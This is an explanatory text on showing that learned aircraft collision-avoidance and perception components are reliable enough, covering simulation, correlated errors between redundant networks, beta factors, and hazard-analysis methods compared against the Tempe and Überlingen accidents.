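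Making the simulated encounters realistic is then difficult. Katz and colleagues describe how the developers of ACAS X extracted encounters from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States and fitted two linked probability models to them. One generates the starting positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the other generates their movements from one moment to the next. The models preserve relationships between the variables, such as the fact that aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. Where air traffic control coordinates the two aircraft, the model generates their paths together, and elsewhere it generates them separately. Other models cover gliders, balloons and small drones. For new types of aircraft with little recorded traffic, developers have to rely on expert judgment.

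A simulated result of 10⁻⁹ depends on the model being right about the rarest encounters as well as the common ones, and nine months of radar data contain few rare encounters. It also depends on future traffic resembling past traffic. For a camera channel, the simulation must produce images too. An error of a few pixels in how it draws a distant glider could greatly change the miss rate, and such an error can't be detected from radar tracks.

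Flight tests provide some check on simulations. While developing ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, the team flew 279 scripted encounters and used the data to correct its simulations. Even if all 279 had gone perfectly, the rule of three would have put an upper bound of only about 1 in 93 on the failure probability. Katz and colleagues say that such flights are not meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements. A later nine-month trial with airline pilots showed that the traffic alerts and tracking software still needed changes after years of simulation.

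### Searching for rare failures

Simulation takes longer if the failures are much rarer, or if each encounter needs detailed images. Importance sampling reduces the work by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. Each failure counts with the weight

weight = probability of the encounter in real traffic / probability of choosing it in the simulation

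Suppose a system fails only when an intruder climbs steeply from below. This happens in 1 encounter in 10,000, and the system fails in half of those cases. Its true failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so ordinary simulation would produce one failure every 20,000 runs on average. If testers make half of their simulated encounters steep climbs, 1,000 runs produce about 250 failures. Each failure has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000, so the estimate is 250/1,000 × 1/5,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁵.

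The testers needed few simulations because they already knew which encounters were likely to cause failures. If the system also failed against slow intruders approaching from behind, and the simulation rarely chose those, the estimate would be too low and would still look precise. The cross-entropy method automatically shifts the sampling towards failures as it finds them, but it can adjust only to failures it has found. The estimate also depends on the encounter model, which supplies the weights. If steep climbs are ten times as common as they are in the model, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate.

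Adaptive stress testing searches for failures instead of estimating their probability. A learning program controls the simulated traffic and receives a reward for finding the most likely failures. Katz and colleagues report that collision avoidance was one of its first uses. The method is good for finding weaknesses before an aircraft flies, but a search that finds no failures does not establish the system's failure probability.

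### Prior evidence

Engineers rarely start a test knowing nothing. They may have experience with an earlier version, or reason to trust the way a team works. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with the test results. In the simplest version, the engineers express their earlier knowledge as if it were m trials without a failure. After n real trials without a failure, the 95% bound becomes

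p ≈ 3/(m + n)

This can help with a modest claim but does little for an extreme one. If a similar detector with a good record justifies setting m to 5,000, the sign detector needs 10,000 encounters instead of 15,000. But a team with 3,000 test hours that wants to claim 10⁻⁹ per hour would have to treat its earlier knowledge as equivalent to almost 3 billion hours. The test would then contribute only one millionth of the evidence, and the rest would be the team's own prior judgment.

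Another kind of prior assigns some probability to the program having no errors at all. That may be reasonable for a small network with a proof of safety, but a detector that misses 1 intruder in 100 is already known to have errors. Dong and colleagues also say that the necessary prior knowledge is quite hard to collect for learned components.

All these replies also assume that the argument contains no mistake. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting claims of extremely improbable accidents are often wrong. Suppose a calculation gives 10⁻⁹ per hour, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it rests on a serious error and the true rate is 10⁻⁵. The expected rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, eleven times the objective, and almost all of it comes from the possible error, which more simulated encounters would not reduce.

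### Evidence after retraining

Developers will want to retrain a network when they collect new images, but each retrained version is a new function, and most measurements made on the old version don't apply to it.

| Evidence | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards, severities and limits | Yes | They concern the consequences of an error, not its frequency |
| Encounter model and shares of use | Yes, if the aircraft's use stays the same | They describe the traffic |
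| Test images and labels | Only if developers did not use them to improve the network | Otherwise the new version may do well on these images and no others |
| Failure counts and local error rates | No | They describe the old network |
| Proofs and stored corrections | No | They hold for one set of weights |
| Monitor's measured miss rate | No | Testers measured it on the old network's errors |

Littlewood and Strigini explain the reason for this strictness. Even a small repair to a conventional program can introduce a new error, which could be worse than the original by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the new program for a long time without a failure. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so there is even less reason to assume that the network will still succeed where it did before.

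It may seem that testers could run a smaller test that only compares the two versions. The new version's failure probability is at most the old one's plus the probability that the new version fails where the old one succeeded:

P(new fails) ≤ P(old fails) + P(new fails and old succeeds)

If the old version passed 15,000 encounters, its bound is 2 × 10⁻⁴. To keep the sum close to that, the comparison has to cover well over 15,000 encounters, which would be enough to test the new version from scratch.

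They can collect less new data, however, if they recorded the images during the first test and kept them from the developers. They can then replay the images through the new network overnight. This works only until the first alert, because after that the pilot would have turned at a different moment and the camera would have seen different images. Simulated encounters do not have this limitation, but they can still require a lot of resources. Katz and colleagues describe spending 15 months alternating between adjusting the ACAS X logic and evaluating it, and say the resources needed to rerun the evaluation after each change were a problem.

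### What would settle the dispute

For a minor failure condition, an experiment could settle the question. The sign detector's developers would fix the network, state which airports and weather it is for, and have someone else choose at least 15,000 separate approaches that match. If the system confirmed every sign, the claim of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would hold for those conditions. Service records can then test whether the approaches were representative. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each making 1,000 flights a year and passing two signs per flight, would pass 200,000 signs a year. Airport maps show where the signs are, so the operator could count the ones the system missed. At the claimed limit, it would miss about 40 a year. A count of 200 would show that the test had sampled the wrong conditions, and because the failure condition is minor, the operator could discover this without any deaths.

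No such experiment is possible for a catastrophic condition. Service experience could not confirm a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour within the life of the aircraft, though it could refute one quite quickly, because if the claim were true, the probability of even one such failure in the first 5 million hours would be only 0.5%. Simulation could supply the number of encounters, but someone would have to show that it is correct about events that occur once in a billion hours, and the only direct evidence for that is service experience that nobody has. Butler and Finelli saw two options, relaxing the requirement to a level that testing can reach or no longer relying on experiments, and neither appealed to them.

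Engineers who use learned components have two options. They can check every case, as the safety nets do on their grid, but only if a table of right answers exists. They can also set the network a moderate target that 15,000 encounters can support, and add a second channel so that both must fail before anyone is in danger. If two channels each miss 2 intruders in 10,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same intruder 4 times in 100 million.

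## When errors are not independent

The figure of 4 in 100 million holds only if a miss by one channel does not make a miss by the other more likely. Testers usually measure each channel alone, so they do not know how often one channel misses an intruder that the other has missed. If 1% of one channel's misses came from conditions that always defeat the other channel too, both would miss about 2 intruders in a million, 50 times the rate calculated by assuming independence.

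### Twelve images of one sign

Pai's sign detector relies on errors being independent between images in a single channel. Its network may miss a No Entry sign in 10% of images, and the system fails if it misses the sign in at least 7 of 12 images. If the misses were independent, the system would fail on 5 × 10⁻⁵ of signs. But the aircraft moves only about 1.5 meters between images, and the sign looks only 29% wider at the end of the 1.2-second sequence than at the start. The sun, the background and any dirt on the sign hardly change.

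Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, guess that images taken less than 1 meter apart on a road are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 meters. The 12 sign images span about 19 meters, so by that guess they count as roughly two independent images. The table shows the effect of this and some other invented correlation patterns, with the network missing 10% of images in every row.

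| Pattern of misses | Signs the system fails to confirm | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 0.005% | A quarter |
| Two independent looks, each giving six identical results | 1% | 50 times |
| 1 sign in 50 is hard (80% of images missed), the rest are easier (8.6%) | 2% | About 100 times |
| The same signs missed in every image | 10% | 500 times |
| Exactly 7 of 12 images missed at 17% of signs, none elsewhere | 17% | About 860 times |

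Pai replies that he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that testers must check the finished component on real image sequences. He adds that random misses fall between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is consistently wrong. A component that meets all ten requirements, the first of which is the limit per sign, will therefore meet the safety objective.

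This reply works only because the list includes the per-sign limit. Every network in the table meets the per-image requirement, but only the first meets the per-sign limit. To guarantee that limit whatever the pattern of misses, a network could miss at most 1 image in 8,600. Testing on real sequences exposes the problem quickly. If the system fails at 1 sign in 100, a test of 300 separate approaches has a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But a buyer who puts only the 10% figure in a supplier's contract could receive a network that meets the contract and still fails to confirm one sign in ten.

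### Two cameras and a hard encounter

Adding a second network that processes the same scene raises a similar problem. Two copies of one network would add little, because they give identical outputs. According to *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020), comparing such copies should reveal only random hardware errors. Engineers would therefore train two different networks.

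Programmers have tried the same idea, called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer compares the results or takes a vote. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how often such programs fail together. They imagined a large population of programs that different teams might write for the same job. Let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how difficult the input is. For two programs picked at random,

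P(both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

The averages weight each input by how often it occurs. The squared average is the product that an ordinary fault tree would use. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so separately written programs fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never communicate.

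Suppose that two camera detectors on the light aircraft find every intruder in 95% of encounters. The other 5% are hard, perhaps because the intruder is in front of a dark forest, and each detector misses 20% of those. These numbers are invented. Then

each detector misses: 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

both miss: 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002

The fault tree multiplies the two miss rates to get 0.0001, but both detectors miss the same intruder 20 times as often as that. Their misses are independent within the hard encounters. The dependence comes entirely from averaging easy and hard encounters together.

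Assuming that programs fail independently overstates the benefit of voting, and the error grows with the number of programs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population in which at most a tenth of the programs failed on any given input and none failed on about 99% of inputs. A single program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five programs reduced this failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas independence predicted a factor of more than 100,000. Getting the failure probability below 10⁻⁹ took 17 programs, compared with five if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume the proportion of programs that fail on each input because almost nobody had measured it.

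Difficulty is much easier to measure for neural networks, because a computer can repeat the training. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 60,000 training runs of one kind of network. Of the resulting networks, 36.2% were right about one test image and 60.7% were right about another. Two networks picked at random would therefore both be wrong about the first image 41% of the time and the second 15% of the time.

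### Twenty-seven programs

Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the experimenters ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

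Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed together. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California 936 times. By chance they would probably have had no failures in common, but the California program failed on all 323 tests that the Virginia program failed.

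Some of the shared errors were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the computer works with limited precision. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student recognized only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

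They caution against extending the result too far, since it comes from one small problem for which the longest program had 1,004 lines. The result shows that the reliability of N-version programming can fall well short of the figure calculated by assuming independence, but it doesn't show that the technique is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) attributes shared errors partly to ambiguous specifications, similar training and common reference material. Separately trained networks can share errors for much the same reasons. Two suppliers may use the same public collection of aircraft pictures and the same labeling rules, or start from the same pretrained model.

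### Errors shared between networks

Gottschalk and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of small image classifiers go together. They used the correlation ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two networks with the same error rate are always wrong on the same images. If each network has error rate p, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

On handwritten letters, two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.58. On small color photographs, the same change reduced the correlation from about 0.74 to about 0.65. Using a different architecture or a different way of setting the starting weights made almost no difference, so a developer is unlikely to get independence by buying a second network design and training it on the same data.

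The table applies several correlations to a pair of detectors that each miss 1 encounter in 100.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Encounters both miss, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independence | 1 |
| 0.01 | Invented | 2 |
| 0.19 | The two cameras with 5% hard encounters | 20 |
| 0.25 | Networks that see an object from different angles | 26 |
| 0.58 | Letters, separate training images | 58 |
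| 0.71 | Letters, same training images | 71 |
| 1 | Identical networks | 100 |

The last four rows are not predictions for aircraft, because the classifiers made errors on 9% to 34% of images, and their errors might overlap more or less if they were as accurate as the camera detectors. But the invented example, in which both cameras missed 20 times as many intruders as they would if their errors were independent, assumed a weaker correlation than that of any pair of networks that saw the same images and were not specially trained to make different errors.

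Five networks fared little better than two. On the letters, all five were wrong at the same time in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2 in a million if their errors were independent. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried penalizing shared errors during training. A light penalty raised the joint accuracy of two networks by almost one percentage point. A very heavy penalty brought their correlation below 0.3, but their average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

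The networks' errors overlapped most where the networks were most confident. When they were trained on separate data, the correlation was around 0.25 for the eighth of the letters on which they were least confident, and almost 1 for those on which they were most confident. Some of the shared confident errors may be mislabeled letters, since any good network will give a different answer from a wrong label. If others are real errors, agreement between two confident networks is weak evidence that they are right.

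*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a related effect in which detectors built by different people to spot AI-generated images tended to abstain on the same pictures.

### A camera and a transponder receiver

The light aircraft's two channels seem much less likely to share errors, because one uses light and the other uses radio. The first fault tree gave a combined miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the product of a camera miss rate of 1 in 100 and a transponder miss rate of 1 in 1,000. The calculation assumed that every intruder had a working transponder and that the receiver sometimes failed.

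Now suppose that the receiver never fails, but 1 intruder in 1,000 is a small aircraft with no transponder. The transponder channel still misses 1 encounter in 1,000. Small aircraft are also hard to see, so the camera misses half of these, although its overall miss rate is still 1 in 100. Then

P(both miss) = 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

This is 5 encounters in 10,000, or 50 times the figure in the first fault tree. With one conflicting intruder per 1,000 flight hours, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, five times the large-airplane objective for a hazardous condition.

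These numbers are also invented, but the connection is plausible because gliders and ultralights are small and often carry no transponder. Testing each channel separately would not reveal the problem, because each has exactly the miss rate its manufacturer promised.

In the closest experimental comparison, Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digit from different angles, as a simplified version of different sensors. The correlation in the table is 0.25, much lower than for networks that saw identical images but still far from zero. Five viewing angles are less diverse than a camera and a radio, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a real pair of sensors would behave.

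### Common causes and the beta factor

Aviation engineers check that the inputs to an AND gate are independent before they accept it. ARP4761A includes a three-part common cause analysis for this purpose. Engineers look for equipment installed so close together that one leak or fire could disable both channels. They consider outside events, such as a bird strike or a burst tire. They also check for shared designs, suppliers, software and maintenance mistakes that could violate the independence assumed in the fault tree.

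These checks would find a power supply that feeds both the camera and the receiver. They could easily overlook the glider, because the common cause is the intruder and not anything on board. To include it, the team would have to ask, at each AND gate, which encounters are hard for both inputs. It could then give those encounters their own branch. If the receiver also fails for 1 hour in 1,000, as in the first fault tree, the calculation is

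P(both miss) = P(no transponder) × P(camera misses given no transponder) + P(transponder) × P(receiver dead) × P(camera misses given transponder)

= 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001 × 0.0095

≈ 0.00051

Almost all the risk is in the first branch, so a more reliable receiver would hardly help. A camera that is better at finding gliders would help, as would a rule requiring every aircraft near the airfield to carry a transponder.

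Many common causes are too numerous or too obscure to draw separately. In other industries, engineers often cover them with a single number, the beta factor (β), which is the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. For two similar channels with failure probability p,

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

If β is even a few percent, the first term usually dominates, so the result depends far more on β than on how the rest of the failures combine.

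Engineers rarely have enough data to measure β. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets them estimate it from 37 checklist questions covering eight influences, as Govardhan Rao et al. describe. The influences include the physical separation of the channels, the environment and staff training. The estimate also depends on whether diagnostic tests can reveal a dangerous failure.

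A β estimated from this checklist does not transfer to a pair of networks. The two cameras could have separate housings, wiring and power supplies, and be given a β of, say, 5%. The formula would then give about 6 shared misses in 10,000 encounters. The invented pair has 20, which corresponds to a β of about 19%. Separate wiring does not keep both networks from missing an intruder against a dark forest. Diagnostic tests also deserve little credit, since they cannot detect the misses of a working network.

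When the channels use different sensors, one β is not enough. Both channels miss the same 5 encounters in 10,000, which is half of the transponder channel's misses but only a twentieth of the camera channel's. An engineer who took 5% from the camera's test results and applied it to the transponder channel's miss rate would calculate a risk ten times too low.

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, adapt the beta factor to the software of digital control systems. They define a common cause failure by two elements: a shared cause and a coupling mechanism through which it affects several components. For two neural networks, overlapping training images could be the coupling mechanism. The beta factor may therefore be useful for learned components, but its value has to come from testing the components together. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine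 Learning Models* (2025) lists deriving bounds on error correlation, even for simple models, as work still to be done.

Until engineers have such evidence, they should be cautious about assuming that two cameras fail independently. Under the FAA's rule against single failures, a second camera might not count as protection against a catastrophic condition if they cannot show that it is independent of the first.

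### What a second channel is worth

A second channel can still be worth adding. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites later work by Hatton, who showed that several versions can give useful gains without independence. In the invented example, the second camera reduces missed intruders from 100 to 20 per 10,000 encounters. That fivefold improvement is worth having, though it is much smaller than the hundredfold improvement calculated from the fault tree.

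Diversity can do better still when the channels have different weaknesses. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both programs come from the same population. If two kinds of detector, A and B, find different inputs difficult, the formula becomes

P(both miss) = (average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two θs

The covariance is negative if the encounters that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that the light aircraft carries a radar as well as a camera. As before, 4% of encounters have low sun, where the camera misses 16% of intruders, and it misses 0.375% elsewhere. The radar is indifferent to the sun and happens to do best in the clear weather in which low sun is a problem. It misses 0.1% of intruders in low sun and 1.04% elsewhere. Both sensors miss 1% overall. If their misses are independent within each group, then

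P(both miss) = 0.04 × 0.16 × 0.001 + 0.96 × 0.00375 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.000044

This is less than half the product of 0.0001, so here the independence calculation would be too pessimistic.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) bases a design for automated cars on this argument. According to the paper, combining camera, radar and lidar data into one picture gives overlapping views but no independence. It proposes two channels that can each drive safely, one using only cameras and the other using only radar and lidar. Mud on a camera lens would then affect only the first channel, and a metal plate that interferes with the radar would affect only the second.

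The physical argument for independence is convincing for mud and sunlight, but software and calibration faults can affect every sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes software that freezes or delays data before the system combines it, and calibration errors that shift objects' measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Separate channels need separate software and calibration to avoid these shared faults.

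To measure the benefit, testers have to run both channels on the same encounters and keep the results for each one. For the two invented cameras, a test of 15,000 encounters might give these counts:

| | Second camera finds the intruder | Second camera misses it |
|---|---|---|
| First camera finds the intruder | 14,730 | 120 |
| First camera misses it | 120 | 30 |

If the errors were independent, we would expect one or two shared misses, so observing 30 is enough to reject independence. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) similarly compares the observed reliability of a vote among programs written by language models with the reliability expected if their failures were independent.

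Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures for object detectors that do not depend on how the system combines their results. One is the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and the other is the share that all of them get right. The reliability of any voting rule must lie between the two, because no vote can recover an object that every detector missed. Leaving false detections aside, the counts above give 99.8% and 98.2%, so a developer can see before designing the vote that no rule will find more than 99.8% of intruders. Nagao and Machida also warn against aiming for nearly equal figures, because detectors that are always right together add little to each other.

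Demonstrating independence takes far more data than refuting it. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that the correlation between two channels must be about as small as their individual error rates before multiplying those rates gives a fair estimate of how often both channels fail. For two channels that each miss 2 intruders in 10,000, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 68 million joint encounters by their formula, even if the true correlation is zero. Testing the combined system directly against a limit of 4 in 100 million would take 75 million encounters without a failure, so splitting the system into two channels reduces the number of encounters needed by only about 9%.

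Testers can still save effort where they know of a shared difficulty. They can hire gliders without transponders, stage 400 encounters, and count how many the camera misses, rather than wait for such a glider to turn up once in 1,000 encounters. If the camera misses 200, the conditional probability in the fault tree is 0.5, give or take 0.05. Testers need another source for the share of such aircraft in local traffic, and radar that relies on transponder replies will not count them.

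## Which hazards each method finds and misses

Joint tests and staged encounters can measure only the hazards that a team has already listed. Supporters of STPA say that lists based on failures leave out accidents in which nothing breaks. Investigators have reconstructed two such accidents almost second by second, so we can check which entry in each method would have covered them. A few studies have also applied two methods to the same system and compared the results.

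### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for testing was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise the car but was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the impact.

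The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes the software's record of what it detected.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
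| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays in place, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the earlier positions and usually treated the object as stationary. When a class lasted long enough for the software to detect movement, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would stay in that lane. It therefore never predicted that the woman would cross. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its last label for her was "bicycle".

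By then, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software was allowed to use. In such an emergency, the system was designed to delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over, without alerting the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After that second, the software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits. In that case, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow gradually, without braking hard to reduce the impact.

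The delay probably mattered less than the lost history. The car's deceleration was limited to 7 meters per second squared and could build up by at most 5 meters per second squared each second. Stopping from 44.6 miles per hour within those limits takes about 42 meters, so the car would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact to stop in time. The radar had detected her more than three seconds before that point. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within the same limits, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour instead of 39.

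### Überlingen, 2002

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were both flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. The times below come from the German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) and the FAA's accident summary, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

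| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS alerts both crews to traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
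| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. Their flight manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The Boeing operator's manual followed FAA guidance, which told pilots to obey the advisory. According to the FAA, the investigators concluded that both crews were following the procedures they had trained in.

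According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controller noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew descended against the advisory. The BFU also blames incomplete and partly contradictory international and national rules on TCAS. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as saying that the design of TCAS allowed for only one procedure after an advisory, which was to follow it. The estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of 62 when both aircraft carry it is also based on the assumption that crews follow advisories.

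### Matching the accidents to the methods

| | Tempe | Überlingen |
|---|---|---|
| Row in a hazard table | Late response with a threat present | None for TCAS itself. For the whole aircraft, a maneuver in the wrong direction |
| Guideword | "Intermittent" for the changing labels, "other than" for a pedestrian labeled as a vehicle | "As well as" for an instruction that arrives alongside a TCAS advisory |
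| Unsafe control action | Software brakes too late while a pedestrian is crossing into the car's lane | Crew continues to descend after TCAS has advised a climb |
| Fault tree of component failures | Nothing, because the system reported no failed sensor or software | The controller's missing equipment, but not the crew's choice |

A hazard table for TCAS would have missed the conflict at Überlingen between the controller's instructions and a TCAS advisory, because the advisories were compatible with each other. None of the usual rows, such as a lost, false or late alert, describes a correct advisory that a pilot has reason to disobey. A guideword team would have found the conflict only if its diagram included the controller's radio calls. Guidewords such as "late" and "reverse" would then have applied. The first instruction was late because the controller could no longer ensure the required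 separation, and "reverse" describes the controller telling the Tupolev crew that the traffic was to their right when the Boeing was coming from their left.

STPA fits this accident best, because its control structure would normally include everyone who can give the crew an instruction. It also accounts for when each instruction was given. The controller's first call came seven seconds before the advisory, so it did not contradict TCAS when he made it. His repeated call did contradict TCAS, but he received no report of an advisory until 16 seconds later. An analyst looking for missing feedback would ask how a controller finds out that TCAS has issued an advisory.

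A fault tree would have explained much of what went wrong on the controller's side. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert on the controller's radar and the main telephone system, and someone had programmed the backup telephone incorrectly. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to call three times without getting through. The maintenance was a common cause of the kind aviation engineers already look for. But these failures don't explain why the two crews obeyed different authorities.

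Part of the problem was a functional insufficiency in TCAS. It can reverse an advisory that is not working, but here it strengthened both advisories, so the Boeing descended faster toward the altitude of an aircraft that was also descending.

At Tempe, a fault tree would have been most useful for examining Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not prioritize between their commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path, assuming perfect sensors. The emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

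In a fault tree, switching off the Volvo system removes one of three inputs to an AND gate. A collision then requires only a failure of Uber's software and an inattentive operator. Those two events are not independent. The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine that usually works.

The one-second delay would have been harder to find with any of these methods. Uber had recognized false alarms as a hazard and added the delay to address them, but the delay made late responses even later. To catch this kind of problem, a team has to recheck the other entries every time it adds a safeguard.

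### What people already knew

This exercise makes every method look better than it is. The entry "late response" would fit most collisions, so finding it in a table after a crash proves little. The word "intermittent" matches the lost history at Tempe more closely, but an analyst would still have needed to know how the path prediction worked and to choose this entry from perhaps hundreds.

In both cases, somebody knew about the hazard beforehand. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. The company had trained them to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, but the software's design did not account for them.

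Pilots and controllers had similar warnings before the Überlingen collision. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright) describes a near-collision in January 2001 between two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people. Both crews had received correct advisories, but a trainee controller had given one of them a conflicting instruction. Law (2002) collected further incidents in *ACAS Bulletin 1* for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. In the first incident he lists, a controller gave an instruction opposite to an advisory. Law was still preparing the bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened.

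Neither accident is therefore good evidence that engineers needed a new method to discover the hazard, but both show that an analysis depends on who takes part. A test driver at Uber's hazard review, or an airline pilot who had read the Japanese reports, might have contributed more than another set of guidewords.

### Two analysts and one braking system

Researchers can avoid hindsight by applying two methods to a system before anything has gone wrong. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) did this with a car system that detects obstacles with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analyzed the system with STPA. A second used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), working from the same documents without seeing the first researcher's list of hazards.

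The STPA list had 22 hazards and the FMEA list had 21. The paper reports that 13 were common to both, 9 appeared only in the STPA list and 8 only in the FMEA list. However, its table matching the two lists shows that 11 hazards, not 9, appeared only in the STPA list. Two broad STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA entries correspond to only 11 STPA entries. The total of 30 distinct hazards is correct.

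| | Found by STPA only | Found by FMEA only |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 11 | 8 |
| Examples | Braking without need (three versions), missing collision warning | Failure to switch between automatic and manual braking, attacker posing as a sensor |

The STPA analyst missed the hand-over between the driver's braking and the automatic braking, even though STPA is supposed to be good at interactions between a person and a machine. FMEA is designed to find failed parts, but its analyst attributed most of the hazards to software. Neither analyst found any hazard that the researchers classified as human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involved too little human input, but this explanation is slightly odd because the system waits for a driver to respond.

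STPA did better on causes, listing delayed and corrupted messages for many hazards for which FMEA gave only "software defect". FMEA had the advantage of ranking its results. The analyst scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the three scores. The two failed hand-overs scored 80 out of a possible 125, the highest value in the table. The attacker scored only 15 despite maximum severity, because the analyst judged an attack very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead.

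Each method had only one analyst, so the study cannot show whether differences in the results come from the methods or the analysts. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industrial experience, and the STPA analyst had at most five years in the field. The counts also depend on which hazards the researchers treated as the same. They listed "incorrect input from object detection system" as unique to STPA and "erroneous radar and camera" as unique to FMEA, although the two seem to describe the same problem. A missing brake signal in one list also looks much like a failure to control the brakes in the other.

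### Comparisons by STPA's developers

Larger comparisons favor STPA more clearly, but its developers carried out many of them. Sulaman and colleagues describe two that Leveson co-wrote.

One STPA study examined the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned Japanese spacecraft that carried supplies to the International Space Station. Its developers had used fault trees to certify it. The STPA team reported finding every cause in the fault trees, along with others in the software, the system design and the way the parts fit together. The other study examined a procedure that lets airliners change altitude over oceans, where ordinary separation rules would often prevent it. The team found 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

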